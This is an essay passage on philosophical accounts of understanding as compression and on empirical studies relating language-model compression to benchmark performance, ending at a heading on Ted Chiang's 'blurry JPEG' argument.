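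Scientists who depend on computers pose the opposite problem, because they can't generate the results themselves. Wilkenfeld replies that they know what kind of result to expect, know the theory well enough to use the computer properly, and can later reason from the results they remember. The astrophysicist Saul Perlmutter understands a certain type of supernova largely because he remembers calculations he once ran, even if he could never have done every step unaided. Someone who knows only which button starts the program understands very little. This seems a sensible place to draw the line. By this standard, a scientist who gets excellent predictions from a neural network, but has no idea what to expect from it or why, is in much the same position as the person pressing the button.

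Wilkenfeld also raises an objection of his own, in a footnote about curve fitting. He considers 22 data points scattered around a quadratic curve. Intuitively, a person who remembers the quadratic and the error at each point understands the data better than one who remembers a tenth-degree polynomial that follows the points more closely. Wilkenfeld thinks his definition implies the opposite, and he accepts that the tenth-degree curve is better for someone who wants to understand only these 22 points. The quadratic is better for understanding how the data fit into the wider world, because it predicts future points more accurately.

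Wilkenfeld probably concedes too much. A tenth-degree polynomial has eleven coefficients and can't in general pass through 22 points, so a description that uses one must also record the errors. Under Grünwald's rule of (*k*/2) log₂ *n* bits for *k* parameters, the eight coefficients it has beyond a quadratic's three take about 18 bits. If the points really come from a quadratic with normally distributed errors, the extra coefficients typically shrink the remaining errors by about a quarter, which saves only about nine bits. By the measure Wilkenfeld adopted, the quadratic is therefore usually better, even for these 22 points alone. He would have to accept the unwelcome result only for an unlucky sample in which the noise followed the more complicated curve.

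### Must we grasp causes?

The philosopher Edouard Machery objected to Wilkenfeld's definition with cases in which someone seems to understand something without compressing anything. For example, when Wilkenfeld came home late from work and said that a meeting had run long, his six-year-old daughter understood perfectly why he was late, yet she seems to have known only a single cause and compressed nothing. Wilkenfeld replies that his definition only ranks people by how well they understand something. His wife has sat through meetings herself and could say what makes them overrun and how he probably felt, so she understands his lateness better than their daughter does.

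The ranking is plausible, but it leaves open what the daughter's understanding consists in. Many philosophers would say it consists in knowing the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Wesley Salmon and Peter Lipton among those who think that understanding means grasping causal relations. Others, including Jaegwon Kim, Stephen Grimm and John Greco, think more broadly that it means grasping dependence, of which causation is one kind. All of them proposed these views before Wilkenfeld published his.

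Wilkenfeld gives two reasons for not requiring knowledge of causes. The first is that we understand mathematics, which doesn't involve causes. The second is that sometimes the main thing to understand about an event is its effect. For example, he couldn't remember that Archduke Franz Ferdinand was important or that his killers were foreigners, but he could work out both from knowing that the assassination led to the First World War. He agrees that only causal information will do when someone asks *why* an event happened and means what caused it, but he thinks this merely reflects the question.

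He also responds to Grimm's view, on which understanding is a kind of knowledge that involves seeing how a change in one thing would change another. He borrows an example from Alison Hills, in which a student learns from a good book why Napoleon was a great general. Her usually reliable teacher then tells her, wrongly, that he wasn't one. If she ignores the teacher, she arguably no longer *knows* why Napoleon was great, because she has disregarded good evidence that he wasn't, but she still understands why. The example counts against treating understanding as knowledge, but not against the idea that understanding involves seeing what depends on what.

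That idea remains the more serious challenge. A falling barometer and a coming storm both result from a drop in air pressure. Someone who has noticed only that storms follow low readings can greatly shorten a joint record of the two, but he might also expect to prevent a storm by holding the needle up. Wilkenfeld can reply that causal information is more useful to anyone who wants to intervene, but then the usefulness requirement excludes the barometer watcher without any help from compression. Compression would expose his mistake only if the record included cases where somebody had moved the needle.

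### The Sheffer stroke

In 1993 Paul Humphreys published an objection to unificationism that applies just as well to compression. Ordinary propositional logic uses symbols for "not", "and", "or", "if–then" and "if and only if". Henry Sheffer showed in 1913 that a single symbol can replace all five. The Sheffer stroke, written A ↑ B, means "not both A and B". Jean Nicod then found, in 1917, that one axiom written with the stroke is enough for the whole of propositional logic:

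(A ↑ (B ↑ C)) ↑ ((D ↑ (D ↑ D)) ↑ ((E ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ E) ↑ (A ↑ E)))).

This system is about as unified as logic can be, but it makes logic harder to understand.

Wilkenfeld answers that most people can only memorise such a system, so for them it compresses nothing. The student who learned his soundness proof by heart was working with a system whose only connective was the stroke. Some readers suggested to Wilkenfeld that the real problem is unfamiliarity, since nobody uses the stroke in ordinary speech. He replies that Gottlob Frege's system uses only the familiar "not" and "if–then", yet logicians still seem to have gained understanding when they moved from it to natural deduction, which has more rules but is closer to ordinary reasoning.

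Queloz and Beckmann, who reject the claim that understanding *is* compression, answer Humphreys's example without appealing to human limitations. They point out that it reduces only L(M), the length of the system itself, and increases L(D|M), the length of the reasoning people do in it. "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and "A if and only if B" needs twelve letters and eleven strokes instead of two letters and one symbol. The total goes up for everyday reasoning. They add that discovering one symbol is enough is a real advance in understanding for someone who studies the structure of logic.

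Their answer is more precise than Wilkenfeld's, but it doesn't account for abbreviations. A user of the stroke can define "or" once and write A ∨ B from then on. Five such definitions add a little to L(M) and remove the extra length from every later formula, so the total could end up close to that of the ordinary system. The user is then reasoning with the ordinary symbols again. On Wilkenfeld's answer, people would want these symbols back because they can think with them and can hardly think with the stroke.

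### Understanding as a compressible graph

Wilkenfeld leaves open what form the stored representation takes. Morales Carbonell (2023), in *Compressing Graphs*, proposes that it has the structure of a mathematical graph, which is a set of points with lines between them. The points can stand for anything, such as facts, events or steps in a proof, and the lines for any relation between them. He models the structure of the thing to be understood as an external graph. To understand it, a person must have one or more internal graphs that correspond in some way to the external one, and must be able to manipulate them. Morales Carbonell offers this as a necessary condition for understanding, not a complete theory.

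His example of compression uses four points, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and four lines, *ab*, *bc*, *ac* and *cd*. We could list all four lines, or we could say that every point is connected to every other except that *ad* and *bd* are missing, which takes one rule and two corrections. The second description is only slightly shorter here, but the difference grows quickly with the number of points. In a group of 100 people where everyone knows everyone else except for two pairs, one rule and two corrections replace a list of 4,948 acquaintances. The rule corresponds to L(M) and the corrections to L(D|M).

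The main change from Wilkenfeld's account is that connections matter in their own right. Morales Carbonell discusses an example by Georgi Gardiner, in which two robots have the same information about a topic, but one stores it as a plain list and the other also stores links between the items. Gardiner holds that the second robot is in the better position, although its store is longer. Wilkenfeld could agree if the links allowed the robot to generate more information. But on the graph model, a theorist can also count how many lines someone would have to remove to split the graph, and treat a better-connected graph as a sign of better understanding. This clearly distinguishes the student who memorised his proof from the logician. The student's graph is a single chain, so losing one step cuts him off from everything after it, whereas the logician has several routes to most of the steps.

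Lines with arrows can also record which of two things causes the other, which the barometer watcher doesn't know. Morales Carbonell mentions a hypothesis that compression could help find the direction, because when X causes Y, describing X first and then Y given X may take fewer bits than describing Y first and then X given Y. The shortest possible descriptions are almost equally long in either order, as with the tower and its shadow, so any difference would have to come from more limited methods of compression.

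Morales Carbonell also criticises earlier work for failing to separate compression from summarisation. A summary is lossy and keeps only the features that matter for some purpose. Most of what people remember about the world is probably summarised in this way. We can't measure how much such a memory compresses its object, because we would need a complete description of the object to compare it with. At best we can compare one representation with another.

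Even where we can make the comparison, he argues, the more compressed representation may be worse for a given task. His four-point graph fits in a table with a row and a column for each point, which has 16 cells, half of them recording only that a connection is missing. Listing each point's neighbours takes eight entries. But to check whether *a* is connected to *d*, we look in one cell of the table, while with the lists we have to search through the neighbours of *a*. In a graph with thousands of points, a person who had to answer such questions quickly would do better with the table.

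## Can there be compression without understanding, or understanding without compression?

Tycho Brahe spent about two decades recording the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler later reduced those records to three laws, which state that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that planets further from the Sun take longer to orbit it. Queloz and Beckmann compare Kepler with an imaginary stenographer who copies Brahe's catalogue into a much smaller book using shorthand. Both compressed the observations, but only Kepler learned anything about the planets.

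A stenographer's shorthand and Kepler's laws can both shorten Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions, but only Kepler's laws reduce the number of bits needed to record the next position. Suppose each entry gives a planet's position around the sky to the nearest arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. A full circle has 21,600 arcminutes, so a position takes 14.4 bits. Shorthand shortens the words around the number, but tomorrow's position will still take 14.4 bits. If Kepler's laws predict that position to within four arcminutes either way, only nine values remain possible, and choosing among them takes 3.2 bits. The number of bits saved on the existing catalogue would not reveal this difference, because the stenographer could have saved more than Kepler if Brahe had been wordy enough.

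### Compression as a by-product of understanding

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is a by-product of understanding, or in their phrase its "representational shadow". On their account, a person who understands something has a mental model of it. They take this idea from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described an internal representation whose parts are related in much the same way as the parts of the thing it represents. A novice driver may know only that she should pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid circulates through the engine and that a faulty thermostat can block it, so he can work out which repair will help.

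On their definition, a cognitive system understands a domain if and only if it has a structure-sensitive mental model that helps it predict and compress data in that domain. Understanding is deeper when the model is more compressed, predicts new data more accurately and applies to a wider range of data. Newton therefore understood more than Kepler, because Newton's laws also compress the records of moons, comets and tides.

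In this definition, "compress" adds nothing to "predict" when applied to the data, because whatever we can predict takes fewer bits to record. The definition relies on the words "structure-sensitive" to distinguish Kepler from the stenographer. Compression adds something to prediction only in the clause about depth, which counts a shorter model as deeper than a longer one that predicts equally well. That clause needs its own justification, because a model can predict well without being short. Queloz and Beckmann look for that justification in social life.

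### Why people want simple models

Queloz and Beckmann want learners to minimise L(D|M) + λL(M), which is ordinary two-part MDL when λ is 1 and favours shorter models more strongly as λ rises. Suppose one model takes 100 bits to state and the data take another 900 bits to describe with its help, while a second model takes 300 bits and the data then take 650. The second model has the lower total when λ is 1 (950 against 1,000), but the first does when λ is 2 (1,100 against 1,250). A physicist searching for a unifying law may have reason to set λ high, and an ethnographer interested in one culture's peculiarities may have reason to set it low.

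Queloz and Beckmann identify four pressures on human understanding. The first, the need for a model to predict, keeps L(D|M) small. The other three keep L(M) small, because people must be able to hold the model in memory and reason with it, demonstrate it to others, and teach it. Demonstration matters because we often have to decide whom to trust before we have seen much of their work. A patient deciding whether to trust a doctor, for example, can ask her to explain the diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann think limited memory alone would leave us content with fairly untidy models, and that the need to demonstrate and teach explains why we prize a few clear principles.

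This is plausible, though Queloz and Beckmann argue for it from examples rather than from evidence about how people change their models when they have to teach them. It also means that λ serves two purposes, which may require different values. Queloz and Beckmann say that the pressure to communicate and the need to avoid overfitting converge, and both do favour short models. But when data are plentiful, avoiding overfitting justifies only a mild preference for simplicity, while a long model is just as hard for a pupil to learn however much data supports it.

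They then classify understanding into four kinds by how simple the model is and how well it predicts, with no sharp boundaries between the kinds.

| Kind of understanding | Model | Predictive power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elegant | Simple | High | Newton's laws |
| Opaque | Complex | High | Deep learning systems, large climate models |
| Schematic | Simple | Low | A historian's account of why empires fall |
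| Nascent | Complex | Low | Brahe's catalogue |

On this account, we should expect any system trained only for accuracy to have opaque understanding, because it never has to explain its answers to a patient or a pupil.

### The zip file

A program that makes zip files can compress a novel without understanding what it is about. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the program still exploits real patterns. It finds repeated strings and gives common symbols shorter codes, so it crudely predicts what comes next, and researchers have used file compressors to generate new data. They call compression "promiscuous" because people can shorten the same data by exploiting different structures. Kepler shortened the catalogue by exploiting the motion of the planets, while the stenographer exploited its notation.

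They therefore think we should ask which structure a compressor has captured. Structure in a notation or a language can be deep, as the Sheffer stroke shows. A model that captures English grammar has found much more than which words tend to follow which. For a language model, the question is whether it has captured only relations among words or also relations among the things the words describe.

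The reply handles the stenographer case well, but it implies that understanding is very common. A zip program has a model that helps it predict and compress strings, so it would count as understanding them if the definition didn't include the word "cognitive". Queloz and Beckmann seem willing to accept something close to this, since they deny that the stenographer case shows compression without understanding.

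They also give no way to find out which structure a compressor has captured. One way would be to change the notation. If someone translated Brahe's catalogue into Chinese, the old shorthand would be useless, but Kepler's laws would shorten the positions as much as before.

### Practical wisdom

Other critics might object that some of the deepest understanding can't be compressed into rules. Aristotle held that a person with practical wisdom sees what to do in a particular case without applying explicit principles. Similarly, experienced chicken sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks by sex, often can't say how they do it.

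Queloz and Beckmann make four points in reply. First, a mental model can be tacit, like a chess grandmaster's sense of a position. Second, wise people don't store every detail of every predicament they have faced, and their ability to deal with new ones is evidence that they have compressed their experience. Third, prediction includes anticipating which considerations will matter and what a situation calls for. Fourth, understanding comes in degrees, so practical wisdom can be less compressed than mathematical physics and still count as understanding.

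The argument from new cases makes the thesis too easy to satisfy. A judge might remember thousands of past cases in full and decide each new one by finding the closest match. She could deal with new cases, much as Chollet's program could label a new point by copying its nearest neighbour, without compressing anything in her memory. She does compress the data in the sense that anyone who predicts better than chance can shorten a record of what happens. But every successful predictor compresses in that sense, so no example of practical wisdom could count against the thesis.

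The claim that wise people have compact models is more interesting, because it could be false. It would count against the claim if, for example, judges improved only as they remembered more cases. Queloz and Beckmann offer no evidence of this kind for or against it.

Their broad notion of prediction causes a further difficulty, because we can calculate surprisal only for outcomes that somebody can observe. We can observe the position of Venus, or whether an apology ended a quarrel, but not what the right response to the quarrel was. L(D|M) is undefined unless someone specifies what the data are, perhaps the verdicts of other wise people.

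The point about degrees is sounder. With it, Queloz and Beckmann can explain why philosophers have spent centuries looking for moral principles even though Aristotle thought wisdom couldn't be codified. People who have to teach and justify their moral judgements will keep trying to put them into words, whether or not those judgements began as rules.

### Freeborn's extra conditions

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, states outright that compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. On his definition, a system understands some property of a target, such as the shape of a planet's orbit, insofar as it meets four conditions:

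1. It contains an adequate internal model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable "bridge principles" connect the parts of the model with parts of the target.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

The condition about memorising excludes look-up tables, which grow with the number of examples. It also excludes some systems that do compress. A network that recognises cows in photographs might rely on the grass behind them, a short rule that works well as long as the photographs come from farms. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and Freeborn classes it as compression of the wrong kind. His test is to change features that shouldn't matter, such as the background, the lighting or the way the data are encoded, and check that the predictions stay roughly the same. The network that relies on grass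 would fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

Bridge principles exclude models that aren't about the target. Freeborn's example is a student who models the decay of a barium-137m sample with an equation in which the rate of loss is proportional to the amount left. The same equation describes a discharging capacitor. It becomes a model of the barium when the student connects its time variable with the laboratory clock, its quantity with the number of undecayed nuclei and its constant with the measured half-life. In a neural network, the bridge principles include the steps that turn the world into input numbers and the output numbers into predictions. Freeborn requires these steps to be fixed in advance and to run automatically, so that an observer can't supply them afterwards and credit the network with them. A zip program has no bridge principles connecting Brahe's numbers to the planets,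 because it treats those numbers like any others.

The system must also derive the property itself. Researchers can often train a separate program, called a probe, to read a fact from a network's internal activity. A successful probe is evidence that the network contains the information. But if the deployed system never uses that information, Freeborn doesn't count it as part of the system's understanding.

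These conditions are harder for the judge who remembers everything to meet than Queloz and Beckmann's. She stores more with every case, so to that extent she is memorising, however good her verdicts are. Freeborn does accept tacit understanding, though. He grants it to a physicist who catches a ball without calculating its path, and he describes a honeybee colony as having a spatial model spread across many bees, none of which could do the trigonometry alone. He also argues that neural networks often understand, but in fragments.

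Freeborn's treatment of Brahe is more convincing than Queloz and Beckmann's. They say that Brahe couldn't predict the planets' movements, which makes it hard to see how he had even nascent understanding by their definition. Freeborn credits him with a very limited understanding, because he could make short-term predictions by interpolating between recorded positions. A planet moves little from one night to the next, so today's entry can be shorter if yesterday's position is known.

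The weak point of Freeborn's definition is the choice of features that shouldn't matter. He acknowledges that this choice depends on the investigator's interests, so his conditions exclude a shortcut only if the investigator thinks of a change that exposes it. The barometer watcher, for example, will pass if the tests change only the town or the make of barometer, but will fail if somebody holds the needle up. Freeborn mentions a stricter, causal kind of understanding that would require correct predictions about such interventions, but he doesn't develop it.

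### Human and machine categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, claim that language models compress their concepts more than people do but grasp less of their meaning. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from three psychology studies of the 1970s, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

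The researchers compared the ratings with the embeddings of more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion weights. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word. We can treat these lists as points in space and measure the distances between them. They left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose embeddings outsiders can't obtain.

Shani and colleagues first used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match between clusters and categories on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). At their best layers the models scored about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. It predicts missing words from the words on both sides, instead of predicting the next word. The results for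 the input layer, where words have no context, are less clear. The main text gives an average of about 0.45, but the appendix lists scores below 0.3 for every individual model.

The match was much weaker within categories. Shani and colleagues checked whether the words closest to a category's name were also the ones people found most typical. For models that predict the next word, the rank correlations were mostly below 0.2. Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, reached 0.35 to 0.44 on the three sets of ratings.

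Their measure of the trade-off between compression and meaning is

𝓛 = complexity + β × distortion.

Complexity is the number of bits we learn about which item we have when we are told its cluster. Identifying one of eight words takes three bits. If the words form two clusters of four, knowing the cluster gives us one of those bits. If each word has its own cluster, knowing the cluster gives us all three, and if all eight share a cluster, it gives us none. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster, and is used as a measure of lost meaning. A low 𝓛 therefore means few, tight clusters. With β set to 1, the models' clusters had a lower 𝓛 than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively at the expense of meaning, while people keep "inefficient" concepts because they help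 with flexible reasoning.

The comparison can't support that conclusion. It measures distortion by distances in the model's own embedding space, and k-means forms its clusters to make those same distances small. Almost any other grouping of the same words would have more distortion by this measure. The human categories could still score better overall, because k-means ignores complexity, but the comparison strongly favours k-means. A fairer test would also ask people how similar the items are, and score both sets of clusters on those judgements.

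𝓛 also leaves out most of what the philosophical accounts require. It doesn't count the bits needed to state a rule, and it doesn't test whether a model can predict anything new. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics don't capture every aspect of human abstraction or reasoning. The findings on typicality are more relevant, since someone who thought penguins were as typical as robins would be missing something about birds. But distances between embeddings may not show what a model can do with the words. A model could answer every question about typical birds correctly even if its embeddings of "robin" and "penguin" were equally far from "bird".

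By contrast, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, regard human categories as efficiently compressed. They report that human-like categories can also emerge in language models through efficient compression, although some leading models ended up with low-complexity categories instead.

Shani and colleagues also compared 𝓛 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Across 13 models, the correlation was −0.20, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gemma-2-9B had both the highest exam score and the worst 𝓛. Shani and colleagues infer that efficient compression doesn't predict what a model can do. But with only 13 models, a correlation would have to be about 0.55 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate link.

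## Do language models that compress text better also perform better?

Shani and colleagues measured how neatly a model's words cluster. A model's loss on ordinary text measures compression more directly, because it is a code length. Several groups have compared this loss with what models can do.

### How a language model compresses a file

To compress a file with a language model, the sender and the receiver each run a copy of the same trained model, and an arithmetic coder uses the model's probabilities for the next token. The file doesn't have to contain text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used models trained mainly on text to compress one gigabyte each of Wikipedia, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. The Wikipedia data was already text, and the researchers converted the photographs and speech into strings of characters.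 Because the models can take in only a limited amount at a time, the researchers cut the data into chunks of 2,048 bytes and compressed each one separately.

They compared the models with two general-purpose compressors, gzip and LZMA2, and with PNG and FLAC, which are designed for images and sound. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The last column includes the model's weights, at two bytes each, in the compressed size of the Wikipedia text.

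| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Wikipedia, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small network, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

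When its weights aren't counted, Chinchilla beats every standard compressor on all three kinds of data. The paper's abstract gives it better figures still, 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech. The small network, trained only on Wikipedia, does well on Wikipedia but more than doubles the size of everything else. Even large models do better on familiar data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports that gzip compresses most text to about 33% of its original size, and that language models get close to 10%, but only on text like their training data.

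Chinchilla can compress photographs because it picks up patterns from the earlier part of each chunk, without any change to its weights. It may not recognise what the photographs show, since a model can save many bits just by exploiting the fact that neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. The speech chunks last a fraction of a second, less than most spoken words, so Chinchilla must have beaten FLAC without following what anyone was saying.

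### Writing with a file compressor

Delétang and colleagues also ran the conversion in the other direction and used gzip to generate data. They appended each possible next byte to a passage, compressed the result and counted the extra bits. If *x* is the passage so far, *b* a candidate byte and ℓ the compressed length in bits, gzip's implied probability for *b* is proportional to

2^(ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*xb*)).

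A byte that adds one bit fewer than another is therefore twice as likely. The researchers drew a byte at random with these probabilities, added it to the passage and repeated the process.

They gave gzip and Chinchilla the same 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia passage on the House of Lords and let each continue for 100 bytes. Chinchilla wrote grammatical sentences about peers and their titles, though not the ones in the original. gzip produced strings of letters and punctuation with hardly any words, even though it shrinks Wikipedia to a third of its size.

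The comparison was somewhat unfair to gzip, which saves the most space when it can replace a whole repeated string with a reference to an earlier copy. It can rarely do this when text is generated one byte at a time. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and add that there is no strong theoretical guarantee that a good compressor will generate good samples. Still, the result shows how much a program can compress English without being able to write it.

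### Does better understanding give better compression?

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding is Compression*, say that language models that compress text better also perform better. They chose or trained a different model for each kind of data. For images they used iGPT, a network trained to predict pixels, and for speech they trained Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, on an extra 64 megabytes of recordings. iGPT compressed one set of photographs by a factor of 6.32, compared with 2.93 for the image format JPEG-XL, and Llama 3 compressed one set of recordings by a factor of 6.07, compared with 3.23 for the audio format FLAC. Extra training on medical abstracts improved Llama's compression ratio for such abstracts by 8.5%, and extra training on legal texts improved its ratio for legal texts by 38.4%.

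Li and colleagues take these results as support for their claim, but the experiment shows only that training a network to predict legal texts makes it better at predicting them. They assume that a model also understands legal texts better after training on them, and they never measure understanding separately from compression. They could have tested the assumption by giving the model a law exam before and after the training.

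They also say that their method beats Claude Shannon's theoretical limit on compression. It can't, because the limit is what a code built on the true probabilities would achieve, and a better model only gets closer to those probabilities. A version of the work later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Lossless data compression by large models* (2025), a title that doesn't mention understanding.

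### Code length and benchmark scores

A better test needs a separate measure of ability. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 models on 12 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, covering general knowledge, programming and mathematics. For each area, they also collected about 100 million characters of text recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They used web pages for knowledge, Python code for programming, and research papers for mathematics. They measured compression of this text in bits per character because models split text into tokens differently.

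The average score fell almost in a straight line as the average number of bits per character rose. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line, and the scores were typically about three percentage points off the line. For example, Falcon-7b compressed web pages to 0.649 bits per character and averaged 47.9% on the knowledge benchmarks, while Llama-2-70b compressed them to 0.527 bits and averaged 63.1%.

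The correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the test, for example when Huang and colleagues compared knowledge scores with compression of Python code. Some models also didn't fit the trend. Jamba-52b compressed Python better than Deepseek-coder-6.7b (0.244 bits per character versus 0.262) but averaged lower on the programming benchmarks (35.1% versus 46.6%). Huang and colleagues suspect that the Deepseek coding models had trained on private data resembling the tests, but they had no way to check.

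Huang and colleagues had better evidence of leaked questions for the Qwen models in mathematics. Qwen-72b and Llemma-34b compressed the mathematics papers almost equally well, but Qwen averaged 58.1% on the benchmarks and Llemma 42.3%. To check for leaks, they took the 20% of tokens in each question to which a model assigned the lowest probability and averaged their surprisal. An unusually low average suggests that the question was in the model's training data. Qwen's averages were far lower than those of other models on two benchmarks, in a pattern which suggested that its training data might have included questions from one of the actual tests. They therefore left Qwen out when they calculated the correlation for mathematics. This was reasonable because they had evidence besides Qwen's distance from the line, but it means that the line describes only models whose scores they trusted.

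### A later test on programming

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the programming comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation. They then changed the test by collecting new code in nine languages from projects started in 2024 and adding benchmarks for repairing programs, explaining them and predicting what they do. They also briefly trained every model on 4,995 examples in the answer format the benchmarks require. After this training, the number of empty answers StarCoder2-3B returned on one benchmark fell from 136 to one.

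With these changes, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the *logarithm* of the score. This relationship is a curve on which each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. They report an average error of 0.057 for the curve and 0.115 for a straight line, but the first is an error in the logarithm of the score and the second an error in the score itself, so comparing them doesn't show which shape is right.

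For the wider question, it matters more that the correlation disappeared and then came back. Xuyang and colleagues changed the text, the benchmarks and the models' training together, so we can't tell which change restored it. The fit was still poor for the database language SQL, and the correlation did not hold on a difficult benchmark covering many programming languages, where some models kept generating repetitions and meaningless characters. A model can evidently predict code well and still be bad at giving usable answers.

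### What might explain the correlation?

Larger models compress text better and also score better, so size might account for the whole correlation. Huang and colleagues publish figures for each model, which allow a rough check. Among their seven general-purpose models with 6 or 7 billion weights, the correlation between bits per character and average score is still about −0.96 for programming, so size is not the whole explanation there. For knowledge the correlation is −0.81, but it weakens to −0.67 without Mistral-7b, and with only six models left that could easily be chance.

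Training data could explain why models that compress text better also perform better. A model trained on a lot of good code will both predict code better and answer more programming questions, even if neither ability helps the other. The correlation would still provide an easy way to compare models, since fresh text is easier to collect than fresh exam questions. But it wouldn't show that compression produces ability, which Sutskever's argument requires.

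High scores are also not the same as understanding. A shortcut comparable to recognising cows by the grass behind them can help a model both compress ordinary text and answer questions taken from similar text, so both measures can improve without any gain in understanding. Memorising text can also improve compression, which is why Huang and colleagues collected recent material.

The correlation also covers only base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. Much of that training is instruction tuning, which uses questions paired with good answers. Huang and colleagues excluded tuned models because, they argued, these models no longer predict arbitrary text, only answers to queries. They didn't measure the effect. If they are right, tuning lengthens the code for an ordinary web page while making the model more useful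 to most people, so comparing tuned with untuned models could reverse the correlation.

### From models to agentic systems

Many AI systems now combine a language model with tools such as search engines and programs that check its work. Qin and Zhang score each tool by the bits it saves, and they tried this measure on small examples of these agentic systems. In their setup, the sender and receiver share the task description, the model and the tools.

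In their chess experiment, a small program listed the legal moves in each position, and the system assigned probability only to those moves. This cut the code from 9.83 to 6.55 bits per move over 100 games. In another experiment, relevant documents cut the code for each answer from 24.5 to 6.2 bits on average. Irrelevant documents saved only about three bits, and made the code longer for 24 of the 100 questions.

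This measure can detect progress that a success rate would miss. If a tool raises the probability of the right answer from 2^−100 to 2^−10, the system will still almost always fail, but the code becomes 90 bits shorter. Some of the larger reductions are less informative. In one task the system had to generate a protein that passed the same tests as a given one, and feedback on failed attempts cut the average code from 403 to 28 bits. A success takes only about six bits, because the sender only has to say which of 32 random starting points worked. When every attempt fails, the sender must spell out the original protein, and the averages imply that this takes over 1,000 bits. Nearly all of the reduction therefore comes from the failure rate falling from 32% to 2%, which the success rate already showed.

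Savings in bits also don't show who did the understanding. The list of legal moves contains its programmer's knowledge of chess, and a document that contains the answer will shorten the answer's code even if the model only copies it. Qin and Zhang accept that their results are relative to what the two sides share. They say that a tool moves information from the message into the shared system, where their measure doesn't count it.

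### Should the weights count?

The same problem arises for a model on its own, because its weights are also shared information. *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) notes that researchers disagree about whether to count the weights as part of the compressed file. Delétang and colleagues report results with and without them. Huang and colleagues agree that, strictly, the weights should count, but leave them out because their size becomes negligible when a model compresses enough text.

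We can estimate how much text is enough from the compression rates that Delétang and colleagues measured on Wikipedia, assuming that the rates stay the same for any amount of similar text and that each weight takes two bytes. The table shows the total size of the weights and the compressed text for a small and a very large corpus.

| Compressor | Weights (GB) | Total for 1 GB of text (GB) | Total for 10,000 GB of text (GB) |
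|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2 | none | 0.23 | 2,300 |
| Small network, 3.2 million weights | 0.0064 | 0.18 | 1,700 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 2 | 2.11 | 1,132 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 140 | 140.08 | 970 |

For one gigabyte of text, the small network is best, and the largest model needs 140 times as much space as the uncompressed text. For 10,000 gigabytes, the largest model is best. It overtakes LZMA2 at about 950 gigabytes and the smaller Chinchilla at about 4,600. Each corpus Huang and colleagues used is about a tenth of a gigabyte, while the weights of their smallest model, at two bytes each, take up 2.6 gigabytes. If they had counted the weights, the smallest models would have compressed best and the correlation with ability would largely have reversed.

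Someone sending a compressed file can leave out L(M), the length of the model's description, if the receiver already has the weights. Leaving it out is harder to justify when measuring understanding, because a compact rule and a stored list can then look the same. But two bytes per weight is a poor estimate of L(M), because it assumes that every digit of every weight matters. Standard compressors don't improve the estimate much. When Delétang and colleagues compressed the weights of a network with 38 million parameters, gzip reduced the file only to 92.2% of its original size and LZMA2 to 89.1%.

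The prequential code doesn't require choosing how many bits to count for each weight. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) connects the length of this code with the observation that larger models tend to perform better than smaller ones even when their final losses are the same. If the larger model reached that loss after less text, its prequential code is shorter, even though its weights take up far more space.

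## Is a language model a lossy copy of its training text, and does that explain its false statements?

A language model can reproduce a text exactly by decoding a message from a sender. A chatbot has only its weights and the user's question, so it can write text that resembles Wikipedia but can't reproduce it exactly. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that this kind of loss explains why chatbots state falsehoods.

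### The blurry JPEG

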